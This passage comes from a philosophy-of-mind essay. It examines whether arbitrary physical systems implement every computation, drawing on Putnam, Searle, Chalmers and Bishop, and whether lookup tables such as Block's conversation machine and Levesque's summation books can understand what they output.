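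Searle draws a different conclusion from Putnam's. He thinks people could probably exclude the wall by tightening the definition of computation, for example by requiring causal relations among the program's states. His deeper objection is that 0s and 1s are not physical features in the way that mass is, because somebody has to treat a voltage as a 1. He compares computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. Writers on computation, however, describe computers made of trained pigeons, or of cats, mice and cheese. Searle concludes that nobody could *discover* that the brain is a digital computer, as people discovered that the heart pumps blood. He presents his claim that physics alone doesn't make anything a symbol as separate from the Chinese room argument, which was supposed to show that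 handling symbols isn't enough for meaning.

Another of his comparisons suggests a limit to this complaint. He says we might find chair-shaped objects in nature that people could use as chairs, but an object functions as a chair only relative to someone who uses or regards it as one. This seems right, but a flat-topped boulder can serve as a chair and a puddle can't, whoever is looking. Similarly, people can use the 57-parameter network, but not a rock, to find sums they don't already know. That difference doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, even if the word "computes" does.

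Chalmers accepts a weak kind of observer-relativity. Most systems implement more than one automaton, so an observer can choose which description to use, but its accuracy doesn't depend on the observer.

### Chalmers's conditions

According to Chalmers, Putnam's construction shows only that A *was* followed by B on this occasion. An automaton's rule also requires that if the system were in A, however it got there, it would go into B. The rock doesn't meet this requirement even for the changes it did go through, because being in *a* doesn't by itself determine its next state. To predict those changes, Putnam's omniscient being also had to know the outside influences on the rock during the later minutes.

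The rule must also hold for states that didn't occur. An automaton may have further states, with rules such as "C leads to D", that never come up on a particular run. Putnam's mapping gives these states no physical counterparts, so it captures only one run of the automaton. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues that to implement multiplication, a system must repeatedly give the right results for other inputs too, so it isn't enough that something in it once matched 3 × 3 = 9.

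Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. He adds a *clock*, a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. Take an automaton in which A and B alternate and so do C and D. With the dial at 1, label the clock's states A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, label them C, D, C, D. The dial may never leave position 1, but if it were at 2, C would lead to D. If the clock never runs out of states, every rule of the automaton holds. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both parts. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and marks on a rock could act as a dial. So he concedes that a rock may well implement every inputless automaton.

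This doesn't worry him, because inputless automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each one follows a fixed path until it enters a loop. A wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of someone's life, could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but it couldn't do anything else.

When an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on both its current state and the input, so its behaviour can branch. The rock's clock runs the same way whatever the input, so the labels are wrong as soon as the input changes. Putnam grants that his universal claim fails here, since people can't label inputs and outputs however they like. He makes a weaker claim, that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them. This would still be a problem for functionalism, the view that mental states depend on a system's internal organisation, because only behaviour would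 matter.

Chalmers tests the smaller claim on two machines. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other laboriously works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. We would not expect the first to implement the second's calculation. But give it a dial and a record of all its inputs, such as a separate scratch for each one. Now every history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, and we can label that state with whatever state the prime-tester would have reached. All the rules come out true, including those for inputs that never arrive. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but thinks we are stuck with it as long as computations are automata of this kind. (A giant lookup table like Ned Block's may get through in the same way.)

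He avoids this problem by using states that have parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list $[S^1, S^2, \dots, S^n]$, and the next value of each part may depend on the values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate region for each part and the rules hold for every combination of values. For example, a machine that adds two numbers column by column could hold the digits of the current column in one region and the carry in another. If the digits are 4 and 3 and there is no carry, it writes 7, and if someone changes only the carry to 1, it has to write 8. A row of scratches that only records past inputs has no region that works like the carry.

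A cleverer recorder could get round this only by growing very quickly. Its parts can't each record just the inputs, because the rules usually make each part's next state depend on the other parts. So every part has to record the state of all the others. In a machine with three parts, the records triple in length at each step and are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times longer after 100 steps. Chalmers points out that a system imitating a brain this way would outgrow the universe in the equivalent of a fraction of a second.

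He admits that even this doesn't fully solve the problem, because such giant systems are still logically possible. He thinks they shouldn't count as implementations but leaves open which condition would exclude them. The requirement for separate regions may also be too strict, since ordinary computers with virtual memory move the same value from place to place.

Matthias Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, is less impressed by this type of reply. He considers two requirements proposed by the philosopher Jack Copeland: nobody may make up the labels after the event, and the labels must get right what the machine would have done in other circumstances. Scheutz then gives a wall inputs by letting the conditions at its surface during each interval stand for whatever input comes next. He suggests that the second requirement is "vacuously satisfied", because his labels are defined only for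 one particular string of inputs, but labels that limited seem to fail the requirement. His better point is that a PC also stops working properly in a strong magnetic field, so it would be unreasonable to require a computer to follow its rules under all conditions. Chalmers allows for an exception in extraordinary circumstances, but doesn't say which circumstances are extraordinary. Scheutz concludes only that we still need a better theory of implementation.

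### Bishop's rejoinder

Bishop accepts that Putnam's rock matches only a single run, but argues that a single run is enough. If the brake on Turing's wheel stays off all day, the rules for "brake on" are never used, and the wheel follows a fixed sequence. A simple counter, such as a car's odometer, can go through the same sequence if its states are suitably labelled.

Bishop imagines a robot, R1, with all the internal structure that Chalmers requires, and grants for the sake of argument that it has a vivid experience of a red square in front of it. A second robot, R2, goes through the same computational states, but gets them from an arbitrary physical system by Putnam's mapping. Bishop then deletes, one at a time, the branches of R1's program that it doesn't use while it looks at the square, until R1 follows a single fixed path, as R2 does. If R1 has the experience and R2 doesn't, the experience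 must change at some point during the deletions, even though each one removes only something that wasn't running. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that unused branches make no difference to experience, and that if running a program is enough to make R1 conscious, any open system is conscious too. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates the argument and lists rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy among the things that would be conscious.

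The argument is about experience, and it is much less convincing when applied to computation. Chalmers had already come across a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who doubted that blocking an idle connection could change anyone's experience. Chalmers says the puzzle needs its own detailed treatment, but points out that a system's computational organisation consists partly in what the system *would* do in other circumstances. So each deletion may leave R1's current run unchanged and still change which automaton R1 implements.

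The same goes for understanding on an ability-based account. Suppose we replace the 57-parameter adder with a device that can only output the sum of 7,215 and 388. The device behaves exactly as the adder did on that sum, but it can't add other numbers, and that ability is what matters on this account. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience can't use this answer, so for them Bishop's argument remains a serious problem for the claim that the right program is enough for understanding.

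Bishop also considers the objection that R2 is a clockwork toy because it doesn't respond to its input. He replies with a case in which damage to R1's camera link leaves a picture of a red square permanently in its memory. R1 no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program works as before, so presumably its experience doesn't change. The damaged R1 still differs from R2, though, because its program would respond if someone put a blue square into its memory. Chalmers similarly argues that the brain of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed would still react if something stimulated her visual cortex, and that a description of her mind includes this potential even if nothing ever does.

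### Other conditions and other costs

Norton attended a talk by Mark Sprevak, a philosopher who has written a good deal about these triviality arguments. Sprevak went through seven responses and found the last two most promising. On one, a system is a computer if people decide they can use it as one, so whether something is a computer isn't a fact independent of us. On the other, which Sprevak proposed, a computer implements patterns among representations, and a brick wall could be a computer for aliens willing to work out the representations in it. Both responses block the argument that every wall computes everything for everyone, but they make computing depend partly on users, which is close to what Searle said. Norton reports that the other five responses also had supporters in the audience.

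In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) instead keeps the simple mapping account and gives up the claim that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for a mind. The rock can then implement any computation Putnam attributes to it without having any thoughts. But "implements addition" no longer distinguishes the adder from the rock, so we would need other words for what the adder does and the rock doesn't.

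A theory of implementation that excludes rocks may still not protect the claim that implementing the right computation is enough for a mind. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even under theories that avoid universal implementation, one physical system could implement several complex automata at the same time. If the right automaton is enough for a mind, that system could have several minds at once. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the claim. Chalmers had accepted this consequence for a future computer running two sophisticated AI programs, and would expect to find two minds there.

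Other proposals restrict the mapping. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, asks which physical states may count as the same computational state, a question that applies to "s1 or s3". *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) looks for computational structure that doesn't depend on an observer, while granting that every scientific description has to choose its variables and boundaries. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) uses interventions to explain what an arbitrary mapping lacks. Changing a variable in the automaton should correspond to a physical change that leads, by the laws of nature, to the corresponding result. A list of labels for the rock's states provides no such correspondence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a wall a score of about zero for a similar reason, since the wall's molecules produce no independent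 outputs in response to different inputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the most worrying result for neural networks, a triviality argument newer than Putnam's. On this argument, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there are no limits on the translation between the network's values and the algorithm's variables. Researchers can change a network's internal values and watch what happens, but even successful interventions aren't enough to show that it computes a particular algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, because the calculation could be happening in the translation.

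So a claim that the small adder computes carries needs a simple translation, chosen before the test. Zarechnev and Claude's description of its digits and carries looks fairly good by this standard, because it is simple and a reader could check it on sums they didn't use to find it.

### What the four objects compute

On Chalmers's account, a rock does compute something. Every system implements an automaton with one state, and most implement one with two. For example, we could call a rock "warm" above some temperature and "cool" below it, and it would switch between the two fairly reliably as the sun came and went. But no one has a fixed method for feeding two numbers into a rock and reading off their sum that works for sums they didn't use to set it up. If understanding addition requires carrying it out, this is a better reason to say that a rock doesn't understand addition than the remark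 that nothing in it looks like a candidate for understanding.

A thermostat meets the condition that the rock fails. Its strip would close the contact if the room were cold and open it if the room were warm. This is true even on days when neither happens, and nobody has to relabel the strip to keep it true. The small network meets the condition for a much richer computation, because its output changes correctly when any digit of either number changes.

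Passing this test shows only that a system computes. Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the story, and thinks the harder half is to show that minds arise from the properties a computational description picks out. The thermostat passes with two states and one input. A lookup table with a clerk or mechanism to search it also passes, because it would return the right entry for any pair of numbers it lists, including pairs nobody ever looks up. It retrieves answers, and we can't tell this from addition by the outputs alone.

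## Whether a system that only looks up answers can understand them

On an ability-based account that requires only right answers, a lookup table for addition understands the sums it lists. Most people find this hard to believe. Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) quotes a philosophy textbook in which David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson say that someone who can only find square roots by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

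That person would reveal her lack of understanding as soon as someone asked for a root that wasn't in her table. It is harder to say what is missing if the table has a good answer to everything anyone could ask. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes such a table and argues that it has no intelligence, by which he means thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. If he is right that the table has no thoughts, it presumably doesn't understand the sentences it prints either.

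### The definition Block attacks

Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it. He argues against behaviourists, who think that only actual and potential behaviour matters. He first gives the best behaviourist definition of intelligence he can.

The simplest definition says that a system is intelligent if it passes Turing's test. But this treats the test as infallible and makes intelligence depend on the judges, who might reject a clever machine for its machine-like style or accept a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program of 1966, about two hundred lines long, mostly picked out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might respond by asking what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk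 to it in private.

So Block drops the judge. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a "sensible" reply without relying on the idea of intelligence. He also bases his definition on capacity, because a paralysed person, or one pretending to be stupid, is still intelligent. He defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, so a system can't qualify just because the interrogator happened to choose easy questions.

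This definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. A perfect actor could behave as if she were in pain without feeling any, so pain behaviour isn't enough for pain. But it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block designed his machine as a counterexample that would behave as if it were intelligent without being so.

### Aunt Bertha's machine

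The machine works as follows:

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are finitely many.
2. Programmers pick out the strings that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. They record these strings on tape.
4. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
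5. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

The tape would be absurdly long, but Block only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

In another version, the programmers build a tree. They write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could come next, and so on. The machine follows whichever branch matches what the interrogator types.

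Either version meets the definition of conversational intelligence. Yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought up. But the radio itself has no capacity to answer, because the person at the other end has to hear the question first. Block's programmers finish their work before the conversation begins, so the machine can answer without them. It therefore has the capacity that the definition requires, which makes it a counterexample to that definition.

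Block thinks the same method would work for a robot. If Martian eyes sent the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots, only finitely many such series could occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each.

### What the machine rules out

If Block's argument works, a system that gives sensible answers only by retrieving ready-made replies isn't intelligent, so sensible answers aren't enough for intelligence. Block doesn't say which inner processes would be enough. He says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and suggests that this richness may involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more, but doesn't think he has to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

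Block's psychologism can accept many different ways of being intelligent, because it only excludes behaviour that comes from certain processes. To answer the suspicion that it is a prejudice in favour of minds like ours, Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Then psychologists discover that their minds work very differently from ours. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logic explicit. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

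The same applies to addition. A child who counts on her fingers and a network that represents digits as points on an arc work very differently, but Block's argument gives no reason to deny that either understands. A thermostat is a less clear case, because it only has to cover "cold, so turn on" and "warm, so turn off", and with so few cases looking up the response hardly differs from working it out.

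Near the end of the paper, Block describes a robot whose computer contains a full description of your psychology. When somebody asks the robot a question, the computer deduces what you would say and the robot says it. Block suspects that this robot isn't thinking your thoughts, though he admits that his case is incomplete. If he is right, we can't identify every system that only seems to think by looking for a simple process that searches a huge store, because the robot's processing is far from simple.

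### Echoes, definitions and atheists

An obvious objection is that the intelligence of any programmed machine would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that the programmers of his machine thought of its answers themselves. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. But if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, just as our intelligence is ours even if our parents worked hard to develop it. By this standard, the 57-parameter adder isn't simply repeating the work of the people who trained it, unless the sums it gives are somehow stored inside it.

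Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. He replies with a story, supposedly true, about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once. The man plays Black against one and White against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant, but once we learn how he does it, we stop calling him a genius without changing what we mean by "genius".

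This shows that a performance can mislead us, but a behaviourist can accept that. If one of the grandmasters left, the man couldn't play, so his *potential* behaviour is quite unlike a genius's. The story therefore doesn't show that two systems could have all the same potential behaviour but differ in intelligence. To show that, Block has to rely on our reaction to the machine itself.

Block isn't sure what he would say if we discovered that our own brains worked like his machine. If "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing humans have, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist, and remain an atheist. Block also finds it absurd to suppose that someone long ago recorded his words and your response to them and put both in your brain.

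The reply is fair, but it makes his verdict on the machine depend partly on facts about us. In a footnote he seems to concede less. He says he would argue that such a machine fails even a minimal requirement for intelligence, much as an idea fails a minimal requirement for being a tiger.

### Is the fault in what the machine says?

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He thinks the example supports some version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

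Anyone who takes this view has to find something wrong with the behaviour. This is difficult within a single conversation, since the programmers included only sensible replies. McDermott points out that two judges might detect the machine by comparing notes, because the same table produces both conversations. If they had typed the same remarks to the tree version, they would have received exactly the same replies. However, he adds that any physical system would repeat itself if we could return it to its original state, and this is presumably true of a person too.

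Another objection is that a table from last year has no news of this morning's earthquake. Block replies that somebody can be intelligent without knowing about current events, so the programmers could write the part of a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. If the interrogator tells this Crusoe about the earthquake, the tree already has a branch for that remark and for the questions that might follow.

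A more promising difference is that the tree eventually ends, while people could perhaps go on talking indefinitely if nothing like death or distraction stopped them. Block grants this, but says we have to talk about people's inner mechanisms to describe what they could do under such ideal conditions. A behaviourist who did so would be giving up her position.

Ben-Yami's diagnosis fits a small table well. A postcard of single-digit sums doesn't include the answer to 12 + 5, and we can discover that without knowing how anyone finds the entries. The diagnosis is harder to apply to Block's table, because he designed it to contain an answer to every remark the interrogator could make in the hour.

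### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room is another case in which good answers seem to come without understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his summary, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to send back correct answers without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same instructions has nothing the man lacks, so no computer can understand Chinese just by running a program.

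The *systems reply* is that the whole system, made up of the man, the instructions and the symbols, might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorised the instructions and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

A defender of the systems reply can say the man may be wrong about what is going on in his head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produce someone who understands English, even though they do. So the man's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese doesn't show that the system has none.

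Block discusses a case very similar to Searle's, in which a person who knows only English has memorised a set of replies in Chinese. Searle's instructions can be any program, including one that learns, reasons or simulates a brain, whereas Block objects to one kind of program. In a footnote, Block says that some systems run by little people who shuffle symbols are intelligent, and that when such a system isn't, it is because the causal relations between its states don't mirror those between our mental states.

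McDermott notes that if Searle is right, no program understands, including the lookup table, so we don't need Block's argument to rule the table out. Block's argument is more useful to people who think some program could understand but doubt that a table could, because it gives them a reason to rule out the table without ruling out the small network.

### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott isn't convinced that we should rule out understanding in a lookup table. He thinks it's a mistake to conclude that the system understands nothing just because a clerk could look up its answers without understanding them, and he accuses Searle of the same mistake. Like defenders of the systems reply, he wants us to consider the whole system, including the table.

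He then describes how a table could come about without anyone writing the replies. Suppose that a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, except perhaps for her conscious experience. It reads a remark, works out a reply using its stored beliefs, updates those beliefs and waits for the next remark. A compiler, which is a program that translates and rewrites other programs, could then change it as follows:

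1. Replace the general instructions for reacting to a remark with a separate branch for every remark that could arrive.
2. In each branch, the remark and the stored beliefs are now fixed, so work out the reply in advance and leave only an instruction to print it.
3. Repeat this for the next remark, and the one after that, until the hour runs out.

The result is equivalent to Block's table. The original program might have stored the belief that Bertha's husband is called Herb. That entry is gone, but "Herb" still appears in every branch where somebody asks for his name. The program's behaviour never changed, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it stopped being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

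We can do the same thing to a program that adds single digits by replacing its 100 sums with stored answers, one at a time. No single replacement turns the program into a list of answers, but by the end it is just the table on the postcard and doesn't add anything. All the adding happened while we were filling in the table. So McDermott can't show that Bertha's table still thinks just by pointing out that there is no sharp line. The compiler had to work out Bertha's reaction to every possible remark, and if that took any thinking, it may all have happened before the interrogator arrived.

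McDermott could reply that, unlike doing a sum, believing that your husband is called Herb is perhaps just being ready to behave in certain ways, and that the table is as ready as the original program. He does say that, for a system that exists for only an hour, we can analyse every belief into a huge but finite list of such dispositions. But this is close to the behaviourism that Block is attacking, so it won't persuade anyone who already agrees with Block.

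Hans Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, says we can view any robot or human as a compact encoding of a script that has a response to every possible history of inputs. On this view, a mind and its lookup table are the same script, one in compact form and the other written out in full. Hal (1999), in *Re: Implementation*, a message to a mailing list, reports Moravec's suggestion that someone could reconstruct the original program from the table. Hal isn't sure, because the program might have considered answers that it never gave, or kept a secret that no conversation would bring out. A table of the sums of two digits supports Hal's doubt, because one program might add the digits directly while another counts up in ones, but both would produce the same 100 entries.

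Moravec also thinks that, given the right interpretation, the jostling of atoms in a rock is a self-aware mind. Someone who uses his view to argue that a lookup table understands can't then treat the rock as a clear case of something that doesn't.

### Where the table came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, thinks we should ask where a lookup table's answers came from, a question most thought experiments about such tables leave out. "GLUT" stands for "giant lookup table", and "GAZP" refers to a principle he defends, that talk about consciousness generally comes from consciousness somewhere. His subject is consciousness, but we can ask the same question about understanding.

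Almost all possible lookup tables contain gibberish, so it would be an enormous coincidence if one answered like a human by chance. The obvious explanation is that somebody used a description of a human brain to calculate the entries. In that case, Yudkowsky says, the table is like a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness because there is a person on the other end.

A philosopher might reply that the table came out of a bin containing every possible table. If some procedure picked it because it was humanlike, Yudkowsky thinks the procedure is probably conscious. If the philosopher insists it was pure luck, the improbable result comes from the philosopher, who chose to imagine it.

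As Block's radio example already showed, the phone comparison has a problem, because the person on the other end of a phone hears the question, while the people who wrote the table don't. McDermott tries to close this gap. He starts with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha and answers the judge live. He then replaces the actor with a crowd of actors who record a reply to every possible next remark, so one is always ready. The crowd works two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for the whole hour before the conversation starts. McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops communicating with the actors. He therefore rules out any table that actors wrote, because it merely passes on their thoughts.

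This argument also relies on the lack of a sharp line, and it has the same weakness. If you write an objection in the margin of a book and the next page happens to answer it, the dead author still hasn't replied to you. McDermott also seems to treat the two kinds of table inconsistently. He disqualifies a table filled in by actors because the thoughts were theirs, but accepts one that a compiler filled in by working out a program's reactions, even though he assumes that program had mental states.

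The origin of a table explains why its answers are good, and may also explain why talking to it would feel like talking to somebody. If Bertha's joke makes us laugh, somebody's wit probably went into it, and we naturally look for that wit in the machine. But that doesn't show whether the machine understands the joke.

Block thinks a table that came together by "cosmic accident" would be as unintelligent as one that people wrote, because its processing would be just as elementary. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that a table drawn by pure luck wouldn't be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. That reason is very close to what Block was trying to prove about intelligence, and it doesn't depend on where the table came from.

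Psy-Kosh, one of Yudkowsky's readers, asked why we shouldn't also say that the consciousness of a human-level AI belongs to the process that made it. Another reader, JulianMorrison, pointed out that life began by luck and then evolved, so conscious beings can come from something that isn't conscious. Yudkowsky could reply to Psy-Kosh that an AI still has to work out its answer when a question arrives, whereas a table's answers are already stored. But then only the system's present workings matter, and its origin is at most evidence about them.

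Suppose a teacher who understands addition writes a postcard of sums, and a freak printing error produces an identical one. We have a reason to trust the teacher's card, but a clerk would use both in exactly the same way. Someone who thinks understanding also requires the right history might favour the teacher's card. She would then be treating the teacher's knowledge as a reason to credit the card with understanding, whereas Yudkowsky's comparison with a phone attributes the understanding to the teacher.

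## How to tell stored answers from worked-out ones

Correct answers alone don't show whether a system looks them up or works them out. But a table needs a separate entry for every input, so we can count the entries it would need and ask whether anything could hold them. We can also try inputs that nobody is likely to have stored. If we know how big the system is, we can ask whether it would have to grow to handle a larger version of its task.

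### Counting the entries

For some tasks, counting the entries a table would need doesn't show whether a system is using one. A thermostat's table needs two entries and a table of single-digit sums needs 100, so a system that does either job could easily be a table. A table for conversation would need far more entries. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. That makes $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ possible conversations. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about $10^{80}$ atoms, and on Block's figures the number of possible conversations exceeds that by the sixth sentence.

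The tree version of his machine stores only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's sentences multiply the number of branches. If she types half of the 100 sentences, the tree still needs about $10^{750}$ branches.

Block replies that logical possibility is enough, since an imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, we could refute the definition by describing a married man who lives alone, without having to find one.

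He also suggests that the machine may be physically possible. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head, and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Even if the machine is physically impossible, he thinks it is compatible with the laws of human psychology, so the definition can't be one of those laws either.

Block's more practical suggestion is to lower the standard the machine has to meet. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might need just a fairly small set of trees, combined with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program. Block admits that such tricks only delay the point at which the number of stored responses becomes unmanageable, but he thinks they might delay it for long enough.

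McDermott objects to this kind of move, insisting that the table must be exhaustive and not depend on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. This seems right, because Block's comparison with a toaster is persuasive only if the machine does nothing but retrieve stored answers. If it handled remarks that nobody had listed, we would need to know how its tricks worked before calling it unintelligent.

Block's main reply defends his argument about definitions well. But someone who wants to know whether an actual system is a lookup table can ignore tables that couldn't exist.

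### Levesque's two books

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Levesque makes the count easier to follow by replacing the Chinese room with a Summation Room. The person inside can't add, but she receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, follows the instructions in a book and hands back the sum.

Book A is a lookup table for the sum of twenty numbers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, until the reader reaches an entry with the sum. Levesque thinks the reader clearly isn't adding, any more than if she had phoned a friend for the answer.

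The list fits on one page, but Book A needs $(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, so each atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ entries. With the usual figure of $10^{80}$ atoms, each would have to hold $10^{120}$.

Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a 10 by 10 table of single-digit sums and four procedures:

1. PROC1 finds the sum of two digits in the table.
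2. PROC2 uses PROC1 three times to add a single digit to a three-digit number.
3. PROC3 uses PROC2 repeatedly to add up a column of digits, starting from the amount carried from the previous column.
4. PROC4 goes through the columns from right to left. It writes down the last digit of each total and carries the rest, except that it writes down the whole of the final total.

We can run a cut-down version on 47 + 38 + 26. The right-hand column contains 7, 8 and 6. PROC3 starts from 000 and reaches 007, then 015, then 021. To get from 007 to 015, PROC1 looks up row 8, column 7, which contains 15. The 5 becomes the last digit, and the 1 goes into the digit before it. PROC4 writes down the 1 from 021 and carries 002. The left-hand column contains 4, 3 and 2, which take the total from 002 to 006, 009 and 011. PROC4 writes 011 in front of the 1, giving 0111, or 111.

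For the full list of twenty numbers, Book B requires 600 lookups in its 100-entry table, while Book A requires one lookup in its enormous table. So working out an answer can involve many stored answers. The difference is that Book B stores answers to small parts of the problem and reuses them in every column of every list.

Levesque says that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if she has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the marks on the page are numbers. This is plausible if "learned to add" means only that she can carry out addition. But if understanding addition includes seeing why the order of the numbers makes no difference, memorising Book B isn't enough.

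Levesque thinks that even a more cleverly written book could not produce the sums without addition. Nobody can store the complete answers, so the person has to take the numbers apart, work on the parts and combine the results. If her method needs no outside help and extends easily to other lists, he thinks we would call it addition, however strange it looked. He doesn't prove that every possible method fits this description, but it is hard to think of one that doesn't.

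Levesque's Book C is a borderline case. It comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and a person uses the device repeatedly to add up a list of numbers. Levesque counts this as addition in base $10^{10}$, with each ten-digit number treated as a single digit. But if she had only two ten-digit numbers to add, she would use the device once, and he says she would then only be looking up the answer.

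The table inside that device has $10^{20}$ entries, which Levesque thought was about the limit of what people could build. The contest for small networks uses the same task, adding two ten-digit numbers. So the number of entries alone doesn't make a table for this task impossible, though 57 parameters are far too few to hold one.

Levesque concludes that nobody could fake Chinese conversation either, because it is far more complex than adding twenty numbers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* similarly argues that a finite rulebook must contain a method for multiplying if it can answer every question in Chinese that asks for the product of two numbers. Both arguments work against a rulebook that is only a table, but not against Searle's claim about programs in general.

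### Less than half a minute of conversation

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates the longest conversation a physically possible table could cover. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits, which makes about 17 bits a second. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

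He allows one bit of storage in every Planck volume, a cube about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres across, and calls this a gross overestimate. Even a store as large as the universe, whose radius he estimates from its age, would cover only 36.6 seconds of conversation. A radius ten times larger would add 0.6 seconds.

A store that large would also be useless, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. If light must travel from the store's centre to its edge before the conversation ends, the limit on the conversation's length falls to about 27 seconds. With a radius of one mile and a more reasonable density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

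Shieber argues that a conversation this short doesn't count as a Turing test, and concludes that memorizing machines are no objection to the test. Unlike the assumption about storage, the assumption about words doesn't favor the table. The table would have fewer possibilities to cover if the judge kept to predictable remarks, so the limit on the conversation's length applies only if she can say almost anything.

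Block had already considered a definition that would exclude his machine. On this definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. He answers that anyone who adds this condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition is about how the system produces its replies. He adds that if the system only has to postpone the explosion, some version of his machine might qualify. But if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our minds may only postpone it.

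In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) grants that Block is right in principle. But he thinks the extra condition is just a precise way of saying that the system hasn't memorized its replies, and that a conversation can show whether the system meets it. If a system can reply sensibly to whatever people say for longer than any possible table could, it isn't using a complete table. So behaviour can be good evidence about the inner process, even if Block is right that the process matters.

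### Trying new inputs

Someone could still build a table for only the most likely inputs. To catch this, a tester needs inputs that the builder couldn't predict, most easily by choosing them at random. Levesque imagines shrinking Book A to $10^{20}$ of its $10^{200}$ entries. The chance that a random list of twenty numbers is in the smaller book is 1 in $10^{180}$. If the tester takes her lists from a textbook instead, a builder who owns the same textbook could do very well.

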